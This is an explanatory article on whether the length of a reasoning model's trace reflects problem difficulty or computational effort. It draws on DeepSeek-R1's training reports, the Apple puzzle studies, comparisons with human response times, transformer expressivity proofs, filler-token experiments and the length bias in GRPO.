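# Whether the length of a reasoning trace tracks problem difficulty or computational effort

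## Trace length, difficulty and effort: what is being compared

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text before it gives its answer, usually because its developers trained it to do so by reinforcement learning. That text is the reasoning trace, and its length is the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, that it contains. Since OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in 2024, researchers, vendors and journalists have used trace length to gauge how difficult a problem was, or how much effort the model put into it. There is evidence for and against both readings, and some of the disagreement comes from people using "difficulty" and "effort" to mean different things. The names "reasoning model" and "reasoning trace" are conventional and do not settle whether the text is anything like thought.

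### Tokens, traces and rewards

A token may be a short word, part of a longer one, a few digits or a punctuation mark. A language model produces one token at a time and adds each to the input it uses to compute the next. A component called a tokenizer divides text into tokens. Tokenizers differ between models, so the same paragraph might be 900 tokens in one model and 1,000 in another, and raw counts from two models are not strictly comparable.

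Given the sum 17 × 24, a reasoning model might write something like this invented trace, whose first half follows an example in The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*:

> Split 24 into 20 and 4. 17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 68. 340 + 68 = 408. Wait, let me check that another way. 24 × 10 = 240 and 24 × 7 = 168. 240 + 168 = 408. Same result.

The answer appears halfway through the trace, before the second calculation. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of traces from the Chinese company DeepSeek's open model R1, notes that phrases beginning with "wait" or "alternatively" often mark this kind of reconsideration. The second calculation could be useful for catching a slip in the first, or it could be a stylistic habit that training did not remove, but the token count is the same in both cases.

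In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts and the training procedure makes the successful ones more likely. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, made 16 attempts at each question, and a program checked each final answer. The training procedure then updated the model's parameters to raise the probability of the attempts that scored above the group's average, including their traces. R1-Zero also earned a reward for keeping its trace between the right markers. The reward did not depend on whether the steps were valid or how many there were.

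### Four quantities that go by two names

"Difficulty" can mean algorithmic complexity, the number of operations a stated algorithm needs to solve a given problem. In the puzzle Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves regardless of who solves the puzzle, so ten disks need 1,023.

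"Difficulty" can also mean empirical difficulty: how often models or people fail. This depends on who is trying, and it can change while the problem stays the same. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark paper, fits a difficulty value to each of its prompts statistically and finds that average token use rises with that value, roughly exponentially. (The count includes the tokens of the prompt itself, which muddies the comparison a little.)

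"Effort" also has two meanings. It can mean all the computation a model does while generating its output. Every token adds some, so a longer trace from the same model takes more computation almost by definition. In a stricter sense, effort is only the computation that contributes to reaching the answer. A token count can't measure this, because steps that contribute little use as much computation per token as the others. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 paper by Weiyan Shi and colleagues in which between 30% and 60% of the steps in open models' traces had minimal causal effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

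Two examples show how much these quantities can differ. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers by the school method takes 64 single-digit products, plus the carrying and adding. This is laborious but routine, and a careful person with enough paper will usually get it right. The second example is a puzzle that asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares of a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. People can spend a long time trying arrangements, but the solution fits in a sentence or two. Every domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour, so no arrangement works. A program that searched through arrangements would have a huge number to check, while a model whose training data included the puzzle may answer at once. The puzzle's complexity therefore depends on the algorithm used, and its failure rate depends on which solvers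 have seen the trick.

The same gap appears in experiments. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by a team at Apple, tested reasoning models on Tower of Hanoi and on River Crossing, in which several pairs must cross a river in a small boat under a rule about who may stay with whom. A follow-up, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), reports that the models in Apple's experiments seldom got past five valid River Crossing moves, although three pairs with a two-seat boat need only 11 crossings. Some versions of the puzzle, such as six pairs with a three-seat boat, have no solution. A 100% failure rate on those versions reflects the lack of a solution, so it would be odd to call them hard.

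The Apple team measured "reasoning effort" by the number of thinking tokens, and reported that it fell once puzzles passed a certain complexity. This means the traces got shorter and so took less computation to generate. Token counts alone don't show whether the amount of useful computation also fell.

### Who reads length as what

The best-known case for the favourable reading comes from DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training, which they describe as the model learning to solve problems with more "thinking time". They separately claim that R1, in use, allocates computation according to the complexity of the problem, using fewer tokens for simple tasks and more for complex ones. Responses could grow longer during training without this second claim being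 true, since a model might simply learn to write three times as much about everything. Guo and colleagues also concede that R1 still overthinks some simple questions. OpenAI similarly describes its current models as using fewer tokens for simpler tasks and "thinking harder" for complex ones.

In *Position*, a paper from Arizona State University, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) accept that models answer more accurately when they generate intermediate tokens first, but object to treating those tokens as a record of thinking, and particularly to treating their number as "thinking effort". They argue that R1-Zero's traces grew longer because of how the training procedure spreads credit over tokens, and that DeepSeek mistook this for improved reasoning. Their main evidence on problem difficulty comes from small models that learned to solve mazes. Trace length looked proportionate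 on mazes like those in training, but the models often wrote enormous traces for trivially easy mazes of an unfamiliar kind. An earlier paper on those experiments, *Performative Thinking?* (2025), concludes that length reflects how far a problem lies from the training data, not how much computation it would take to solve from scratch.

They offer an alternative, which they label speculative. Some additional text may make a correct answer to a given prompt more probable, and training may teach the model to supply that text, which need not make sense to a human reader. On this view, a long trace brings an unfamiliar problem closer to the model's training data, and its length need not reflect how hard the problem is computationally.

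The maze result is strong evidence against the claim that trace length tracks algorithmic complexity, but weaker evidence against the other readings of length. The models failed on those algorithmically simple mazes, so the mazes were empirically hard for them, and the long traces went with problems they could not solve. Generating the traces also took real computation, however little it achieved. If unfamiliarity is a large part of what makes a problem hard for a model, then "length tracks distance from the training data" and "length tracks difficulty for this model" may be closer than the argument between the two camps suggests.

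Cognitive scientists use trace length for a different purpose, as a measure in models that they can compare with human response time. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), by Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, reports that trace length predicts how long people take, both from problem to problem and from one type of task to another. De Varda counted tokens rather than seconds because a model's processing time depends mostly on the hardware, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains. He told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the actual computation probably takes place in some abstract, non-linguistic form. He and Kambhampati therefore more or less agree that the text is an unreliable account of what goes on inside the model, but they disagree about whether the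 amount of text is still informative.

Trace length might track difficulty simply because of a pattern in the training data. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, suggest that developers trained these models on data in which harder problems came with longer worked solutions, so the models may be reproducing that pattern without allocating extra computation in response to difficulty. This is plausible for models that learned from demonstrations. It fits R1-Zero less easily, since DeepSeek skipped the demonstration stage, though R1-Zero's base model had presumably been trained on many human solutions. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) takes a more cautious position. It treats the comparison with response times as promising but warns that a difference in length need not mean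 a difference in the mental process under study. A difference in response times need not mean that either.

Few people at the AI companies seem troubled by any of this. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and that Apple's results came from a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onward no longer have. He may be right about the quirk, but outsiders would find it hard to check from the traces because OpenAI does not release them.

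### Correlations, and what they run across

Most of the evidence on both sides consists of correlations, which are numbers between −1 and 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely a set of points fits a straight line. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 means they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 means there is no straight-line trend. Spearman's correlation does the same calculation after replacing each value with its rank, from smallest to largest, so it measures only how well the two orderings agree.

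Suppose people take 5, 10, 15 and 20 seconds over four problems, and a model writes 200, 400, 800 and 6,400 tokens. The orderings match exactly, so Spearman's correlation is 1. Pearson's is only about 0.82, because the last trace is so long that the points don't fall close to a straight line. Taking logarithms of the token counts, which turns each doubling into an equal step, raises Pearson's correlation to about 0.96. Trace lengths often include a few very long ones like this, which is why many studies use ranks or logarithms.

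Trace length and human response time may both depend on prompt length, because a wordy problem takes people longer to read and may also lead a model to write more. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.669 between the length of its test items and human response time. It therefore used a partial correlation, which removes whatever prompt length can predict from both trace length and response time, and then correlates the remainders.

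Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared trace lengths with how long people took on a set of visual grid puzzles and found Spearman correlations between 0.16 and 0.30 for five reasoning models. For DeepSeek-V3, which has no separate reasoning trace, the correlation between output length and human time was −0.05. The positive correlations are statistically solid but weak, so trace length would be a poor guide to how long people took on any one puzzle.

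All of these are between-problem comparisons, which test whether the problems with long traces are also the hard ones. A within-problem comparison looks at several attempts at the same problem. If a model writes 2,000 tokens on its first attempt at a puzzle and 5,000 on its second, the puzzle's difficulty cannot explain the gap. The two kinds of comparison can give opposite results. In the human data that Wang reanalysed, people spent longer on the puzzles they more often got wrong, yet on any given puzzle the successful attempts were the longer ones. When the data were combined, the two patterns nearly cancelled, and time seemed almost unrelated to success.

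### What outsiders can count

The public cannot see the traces of many of the most capable models. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish raw traces. Users may see a summary instead, and its length does not indicate how long the trace was. The "chain of thought" that OpenAI released in 2026 for a mathematical proof was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

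OpenAI hides the reasoning tokens but reports how many there were, from a few hundred to tens of thousands, and charges for them as output. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that this makes auditing a problem, since customers pay for text they cannot inspect. Researchers who have only the count also cannot tell a productive trace from a repetitive one. In OpenAI's "pro" mode, the bill covers all the work that went into an answer, so the billed token count may not be the length of a single trace. If generation reaches a token cap, a limit on how much the model may write, the recorded length understates how long the trace would have been.

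OpenAI also offers a "reasoning effort" setting, whose values range from "none" to "max", depending on the model. It is a control that users set in advance, not a measure of effort in the strict sense. It may also have little effect on trace length. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that raising it from low to high barely changed the average length of two models' arithmetic traces.

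## What each additional token adds in computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks with a fixed stack of layers that runs once for every token they generate. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the procedure. The model turns each input token into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each position draw on the positions before it, and a second operation then transforms each position's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, often with some randomness, and adds it to the input for the next step. It also keeps the intermediate results for earlier tokens, so each step only runs the stack on the newest one.

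DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3, which has 61 layers. Every token, whether a comma or the last digit of an answer, passes through all 61.

### The arithmetic cost of a token

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate the number of operations per token as

2N + 2Lnd

N is the number of parameters, the learned numbers inside the model, and each is used in about one multiplication and one addition. The second term is the computation for attention, where L is the number of layers, n the number of tokens in the sequence and d the combined width of the attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention. This term is an average over the sequence. A token can attend only to earlier ones, so the model computes only half of all possible pairs, as *CWM* (2025), a report on a coding model, explains in its derivation. Attention takes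 almost no computation for the first token and about twice the average for the last.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), so N here is 37 billion. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can run such models, lists 128 attention heads of width 128, which makes d 16,384. (DeepSeek-V3 compresses its attention in a way that changes the exact constant, so the attention figures are approximate.) With a short prompt, the totals are:

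| Trace length | Parameter term | Attention term | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 74 trillion | 2 trillion | 76 trillion |
| 10,000 tokens | 740 trillion | 200 trillion | 940 trillion |

A trace ten times as long takes about 12 times the arithmetic. Attention makes up less than 3% of the total for the shorter trace and about 21% for the longer one, and it would equal the parameter term at around 37,000 tokens. Researchers often leave attention out, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) confirms that computation per token reduces to 2N for large models or short contexts. In some other designs, total computation grows only in proportion to length. One is xLSTM, a recurrent network that *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares with transformers.

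Trace length is therefore a decent measure of computation if the model and prompt stay the same. By the same formula, a 1,000-token trace would take about six times as much arithmetic after a 100,000-token document as after a short question, because each new token attends to the whole document. Trace length is an even rougher measure for comparing different models. A 1,000-token trace from Llama 3 70B, which uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token, takes nearly twice as much arithmetic as one from DeepSeek-V3.

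The amount of computation does not depend on which token the model generates. In the 17 × 24 trace, "Wait" takes only very slightly more computation than the 408 that gives the answer, because it comes later. Some researchers try to separate useful computation from the rest by looking at how much a prediction changes from layer to layer, but the model does the same arithmetic however much the prediction changes.

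### Why a trace adds depth

Most of the 74 billion operations happen in parallel. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate how long a chain of operations can be when each one depends on the result of the one before. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they estimate that the longest chain in one pass has at most 11,662 steps, even at the longest input the model accepts. The same pass involves more than 50 billion operations. Doubling the length of the input raises the limit by only 20 steps. Redwood Research (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, finds that a related measure mostly follows the number of layers across open-weight models and has grown slowly in recent years.

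Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the input lists several thousand swaps. Following the ball from swap to swap takes one sequential step per swap. Faster methods combine swaps in parallel, but as far as anyone knows, they also need more layers as the list gets longer, and the model has a fixed number of layers.

Writing out intermediate results gets around this. If the model writes that the ball is now under cup 3, the next pass takes that text as input, so the first layer can use a result from the last. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that an ordinary transformer has no other route from later layers back to earlier ones. Through attention, a layer can use only what the layers below it computed at previous positions.

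Looped transformers are an exception because they run the same layers several times before producing a token, which adds sequential depth without adding text (*Looped Transformers*, 2026). Trace length would be a poorer guide to computation in such a model, since one token might involve two loops or twenty.

### What more steps make possible

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out which problems a transformer could solve if allowed a given number of intermediate tokens. That number depends on the length of the input, n. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a logarithmic allowance is about 10 tokens, a linear one is some multiple of 1,000, and a polynomial one could be 1,000² or 1,000³. They state their results using complexity classes, which group problems by how much time, memory or circuit depth they need as inputs grow.

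| Tokens allowed | What the transformer can solve | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth can solve | Following the five cups through a list of any length |
| Logarithmic | At most the problems solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory | Deciding whether a directed graph has a path between two points |
| Linear | The cups, and anything else that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states | Problems that need much more than n² time |
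| Polynomial | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | Everything harder |

The results for longer traces use a construction in which the transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token carries out one step of the machine and records its state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To work out which symbol the machine is reading now, the transformer adds up the past moves to find the current position, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol it wrote.

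Allowing a transformer a number of reasoning tokens that grows logarithmically with the input length n seems to add very little computational power. Merrill and Sabharwal could not find a concrete problem for which it would help, and Kolaitis and Sengupta list results that place such transformers within TC⁰, the class that already contains transformers with no trace. But in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that for any reasonable allowance of at least n tokens, even a slight increase in the exponent, such as from n to n^1.01, makes some new problem solvable.

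These theorems are about idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal assume the numbers inside the model have just enough precision to store a position in the text. Their constructions also assume attention spreads evenly over the positions it selects, and they use a slightly non-standard form of normalisation. The parameters can be whatever the proof requires, and training might never find them. Several limits in the table also depend on widely believed but unproven conjectures in complexity theory.

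### The shortest trace that will do

In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how short a trace can be while still solving a given problem. One example is parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. A model can solve it by writing a digit after each bit, 1 if the count of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. For 10110, it writes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the final 1 means odd. They proved that the trace's length must grow at least in proportion to the number of bits, so no other method can shorten it by more than a constant factor.

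The proof fixes some of the input bits so that the attention heads focus on them. If the trace is too short, many of the remaining bits cannot affect the output. But flipping any single bit changes the parity, so the model must get some inputs wrong.

Amiri and colleagues found similar limits for multiplication, for finding the median of a list, and for deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. In multiplication, the minimum trace length grows at least in proportion to the number of digits, N. School multiplication takes about N² steps, but a method based on the Fourier transform needs a trace of length only about N log N, so the necessary length doesn't follow the operation count of the familiar algorithm.

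A Turing machine takes about N steps to check whether N bits are all 1s, because it has to read every bit. A transformer needs no trace for this, because one attention head can look for a 0 across the whole input at once. So even in theory, the length of the shortest sufficient trace depends on how much of the work a transformer can do in parallel, and it can be much smaller than the number of operations a step-by-step algorithm would need.

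The bounds assume a fixed number of layers and heads, and unique hard attention, in which each head attends to exactly one position. Real models spread their attention over many positions. This difference matters particularly for parity, because some transformers with softer attention can in principle solve it without any reasoning trace. However, training rarely produces such a solution for long inputs. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic model could learn to solve these problems with much shorter traces.

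They also trained small transformers on strings of up to 500 bits, giving them only every second entry of the running tally, every third, or fewer. The models succeeded with roughly every third entry but not with many fewer, so a trace can be somewhat shorter than one entry per bit but still grows with the input.

Under these assumptions, some families of problems require longer traces for larger inputs, which gives some support to reading length as a sign of problem size. But a lower bound doesn't limit how long a trace can be. A model that could solve a 100-bit parity problem in 100 tokens can still write 10,000, and one that writes only five will still give an answer, which may be right. The bounds also describe only how the minimum length for the worst input of each size grows as inputs get longer, so they can't explain why a model writes 800 tokens about one short question and 6,000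 about another of the same length.

The theoretical results don't describe what a trained model will do. Amiri and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini on parity and multiplication, and found that the length of both models' traces grew at least linearly with the length of the input. This fits the theory, but we would also expect it from models that had simply learned the usual written methods.

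### Filler tokens

In the running tally, the content of each token matters because later passes use it. But every token, whatever its content, also gives the model another pass through its layers, and the extra pass might be useful by itself.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested this with a small transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters. The main task, 3SUM, was to say whether a list of digit groups contained three that add up to a multiple of 10 in every column. The groups 123, 456 and 531 qualify because each column adds up to 10. With lists of 12 three-digit groups, models that had to answer immediately got 66% right, close to chance on this task, even after five times as much training. Models that first received a long row of dots got 100%.

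The dots help because the work splits into independent parts. At each dot, the model can add up one pair of groups. In the next layer, it can check whether any third group completes the pair, and at the answer position it collects the results. No pair depends on the result of another, so the computation fits within four layers. Pfau and colleagues tested whether the model used the dots by freezing it after training and readjusting only its final attention layer to work with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, reaching 98% at 60% of the original number.

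Getting a model to use the dots was difficult. Half of the training examples contained dots, and the other half contained written solutions that listed the sum of every pair, which showed the model how to divide up the work. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than answering immediately. When each step in the written solutions depended on earlier results, the model failed in eight of nine runs to apply what it had learned to the dots. Ordinary human reasoning usually has this step-by-step form, so in 2024 it seemed unlikely that language models would learn to use the dots from normal text.

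Filler tokens give a transformer more room to compute in parallel but add no depth, which limits what they can achieve. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that a transformer with any polynomial number of filler tokens stays within TC⁰, whereas the same number of freely chosen tokens would let it solve every polynomial-time problem. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that such results hold up well when the attention type or model width changes.

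Within that limit, the effect of filler depends on the details of the model. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that filler expands the set of problems a transformer can solve, and found that two-layer models could learn parity with filler but apparently not without it. Amiri and colleagues proved that, under hard attention, the number of dots needed to solve parity with dots alone grows faster than any polynomial in the input length, and in their experiments dots gave little help on long strings. The two proofs assume different kinds of transformer, and real models match neither exactly.

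*LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023) found no benefit from filler for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) found that some newer models do benefit. It tested them on fairly easy competition problems, which they had to answer without any written reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right without filler and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the problem and the answer. When the prompt mentioned filler but none was included, accuracy barely rose, so the wording of the instructions doesn't explain the effect. GPT-5.1, however, gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Pro improved on the competition problems but fell from 53% to 32% on generated arithmetic problems.

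*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports larger gains in open models without special training. On small systems of equations, filler raised accuracy from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 18% to 36% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Greenblatt had seen no clear gain for DeepSeek-V3 on arithmetic, so the effect seems to depend heavily on the task. Accuracy levelled off and then declined when the filler became very long.

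Brauer and colleagues then examined the models' internal states. When the question was the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, they could often recover both numbers from the model's internal state at the filler positions, with the sum appearing just before the answer. They also copied the internal state at the filler positions from one problem into another. This shifted the model toward the first problem's answer, and sometimes made it give that answer, so the model was using what it had computed at those positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning instead, each intermediate value appeared in its internal state just before the model wrote it down. The filler runs looked more like a single pass spread over extra positions.

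A reader therefore can't identify wasted tokens by their content. The "Wait" in the multiplication trace might give the model a useful extra pass, or it might have no effect on the answer. Researchers have to intervene to find out, for example by cutting the trace short and checking whether the answer changes.

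## How training determines trace length

R1-Zero's responses became much longer during training even though its reward ignored length. This can happen when longer attempts succeed more often. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at 17 × 24. Eight check the answer with a second calculation, and six of those are right. The other eight stop after the first calculation, and only three are right. Six of the nine correct attempts include a check, so an update that makes correct attempts more likely also makes checking more likely, and the average trace gets longer. If the longer attempts had failed more often than the shorter ones, the average trace would have become shorter.

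The same update reinforces any "Wait" or restatement of the question in those attempts, even if it didn't improve the answer. Length also depends on the token that ends the response. If an update makes that token less likely after a failed attempt, later attempts will run longer, whether or not the extra text is useful.

### How R1-Zero's responses grew

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's responses lengthened steadily over 10,400 training steps, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Over the same period, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek described the growth in length as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications", and inferred that the extra thinking time had led to new behaviour, such as reflecting on earlier steps and exploring alternative solutions. DeepSeek called a sudden rise in the model's use of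 "wait" during training an "aha moment".

Other details in the same paper don't fit this description well. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the token cap from 32,768 to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped as a result. That is an external modification, although the jump in accuracy suggests the extra room was useful. DeepSeek also says PPO, an older training algorithm, may implicitly penalise length and so keep responses from growing. So by DeepSeek's own account, the choice of algorithm had some influence on length.

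Some of the reflective phrases also predated reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 competition problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, and found "Aha" and "wait" in its responses. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflective responses were not necessarily more accurate.

### The length bias in GRPO

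DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. In its usual form, GRPO adjusts the model's parameters to maximise

J = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ) ] − βD

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E | The average over training questions and the attempts at them |
| G | The number of attempts at each question, 16 for R1-Zero |
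| Tᵢ | The number of tokens in attempt i |
| ρᵢₜ | The current probability of token t in attempt i, divided by its probability when the model wrote it |
| Aᵢ | The advantage: how much better attempt i scored than the rest of its group |
| clip, ε | A limit that stops one update from changing a token's probability too much |
| βD | A penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from a reference copy of the model |

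An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong answer has one of about −0.58. Every token in an attempt has the same advantage.

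Liu and colleagues pointed out that when GRPO divides by Tᵢ, the model drifts towards longer wrong answers and shorter right ones. Suppose two of the wrong answers have 500 and 2,000 tokens. Their advantages are equal, but each token of the shorter answer receives a penalty of 0.58/500, or about 0.0012, while each token of the longer one receives about 0.0003, a quarter as much. Training therefore discourages the longer wrong answer less strongly. With two right answers of the same lengths, each token of the shorter one receives four times as much encouragement.

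Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object to this argument because the longer answer also has four times as many tokens, so the two wrong answers carry the same total penalty. They still reach much the same conclusion, by comparing the first tokens of different responses. If one first token leads to a short correct solution and another to a long one, the token that leads to the short solution normally gets the larger boost, because GRPO divides its credit by a smaller token count. They also prove that a negative advantage always pushes training toward making the end marker less likely, and a positive advantage toward making it more likely.

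Liu and colleagues removed the bias by dividing by a constant instead of Tᵢ. They also dropped the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that nearly all attempts get right or nearly all get wrong. They called the result Dr. GRPO and compared it with GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Responses lengthened under both algorithms while the reward was rising, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward levelled off. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on test problems were also substantially shorter than GRPO's. So the bias accounts for the later, unproductive part of the growth in this experiment, but some growth happened without it.

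It is less clear how much the bias mattered for R1-Zero. The objective in DeepSeek's R1 paper treats each response as a whole and does not divide by length, but the training code may still have done so. Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divided by length, even though PPO's objective does not. They suspect that programmers kept the habit from pretraining, where every piece of text has the same length and the division is harmless.

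Several later recipes changed the weighting. One of them, DAPO, gives every token in every response equal weight, according to *λ-GRPO* (2025). In the example, each token of the 2,000-token wrong answer would then get the same penalty as each token of the 500-token one. *λ-GRPO* calls both DAPO and Dr. GRPO partial remedies and proposes learning the weights instead. Newer algorithms can bring the problem back. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that the bias has little effect in GRPO but a more pronounced one in GSPO, a variant that uses the probability of whole responses, and proposes a version without the bias.

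### Longer traces without better reasoning

Kambhampati's claim that DeepSeek mistook a side effect of training for improved reasoning draws on a broader argument that he and his coauthors made in *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar et al., 2025). GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, regardless of which step made the difference. They argue that this makes it nearly equivalent to a simpler procedure: generate attempts, check the answers, then train the model to imitate the correct attempts and avoid the incorrect ones. The two procedures did about equally well on grade-school word problems.

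They also measured length while training Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining three or four numbers to reach a target. When the model learned only from right answers, its responses stayed about the same length. When it learned from both right and wrong answers, under GRPO or the simpler procedure, its right answers became slightly longer, while its wrong answers first got shorter and then much longer. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) gives a similar account of GRPO, in which training on right answers alone favours short responses and training on wrong answers alone favours long ones.

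Selection could explain some of the lengthening among wrong answers. As the model learns to solve the easier puzzles, the ones it still gets wrong are the harder ones, and these may have had longer responses all along. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model that learned only from right answers also improved a great deal without its wrong answers getting longer. But that model solved only 54% of the test puzzles, compared with 71% for the GRPO model, so learning from wrong answers improved performance as well as lengthening responses. Equal credit also seems not to be enough to cause runaway growth, since Dr. GRPO still gives every token in a response the same credit, and its responses stopped growing in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

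Fatemi and colleagues have the most direct demonstration that responses can grow without any success at all. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from R1, on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every attempt earned the same negative reward. They used PPO, in which a second network predicts the reward at each token and a setting called λ controls how far back from the end of the response the credit reaches. With λ below 1, they show that the average loss, the quantity training tries to reduce, is roughly proportional to

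−R / (T(1 − λ))

where T is the length of the response and R is the final reward minus the network's prediction of it. With λ at its common value of 0.95 and R at −0.5, this comes to 0.02 for a 500-token response and 0.005 for a 2,000-token one. A model that keeps failing can therefore reduce its loss by writing more. In the experiment, the loss fell as the responses grew.

In a similar test, GRPO had the opposite effect, shortening responses to fewer than 80 tokens. When every attempt fails, every advantage is zero, so only the penalty for drifting from the reference model is left. Whether training on impossible problems lengthens or shortens responses thus depends on details of the algorithm that have nothing to do with the problems.

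On problems that the model could sometimes solve, responses got shorter as accuracy improved, under both algorithms. Fatemi and colleagues used this effect to shorten the responses of two distilled R1 models with a second round of PPO on eight problems. Average length fell by 54% for the smaller model and 40% for the larger. They report that accuracy held up, but the average did so only because scores on science questions rose. Both models lost between one and about three percentage points on each of the three mathematics benchmarks.

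They argue that failure leads the model to write more, some of the longer attempts happen to reach the right answer, and training then reinforces those. They do not claim that the extra length is useless, and their view is closer to DeepSeek's than it sounds, since an attempt that succeeds because it ran longer has made some use of the extra tokens. The two views differ mainly on what starts the growth in length.

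### Why some problems get longer traces than others

Growth in trace length during training does not explain why a contest problem gets a longer trace than a simple sum. Data from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, help separate these two effects. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO as a baseline for their own method, and reported average trace lengths on several benchmarks before and after training. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and the other benchmarks consist of competition mathematics.

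| Benchmark | Accuracy after GRPO | Tokens before | Tokens after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.5% | 304 | 825 | 2.7 times |
| MATH | 87.8% | 851 | 2,270 | 2.7 times |
| AMC 2023 | 72.2% | 1,292 | 5,022 | 3.9 times |
| AIME 2024 | 29.6% | 2,317 | 8,077 | 3.5 times |
| AIME 2025 | 22.1% | 1,783 | 7,389 | 4.1 times |

Before reinforcement learning, responses were already longer on harder benchmarks, except that the two AIME years were out of order. Training then made responses roughly three to four times as long, and somewhat more than that on the harder benchmarks. The 14-billion-parameter model shows much the same pattern, but the 4-billion-parameter model wrote longer responses to elementary word problems than to AIME problems before training. Wu and colleagues attribute its high token counts to repetitive output from a model that was poor at following instructions.

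Similarly, Fatemi and colleagues' second round of training roughly halved the average length of responses, but the four benchmarks kept the same order by length for both models. Reinforcement learning can therefore make traces much longer or shorter without changing how easy and hard benchmarks rank by length. This also gives some support to Vankov and colleagues' suggestion that models learn the link between difficulty and length from worked solutions in their training data. Harder problems may also simply need more steps, and both explanations could be true.

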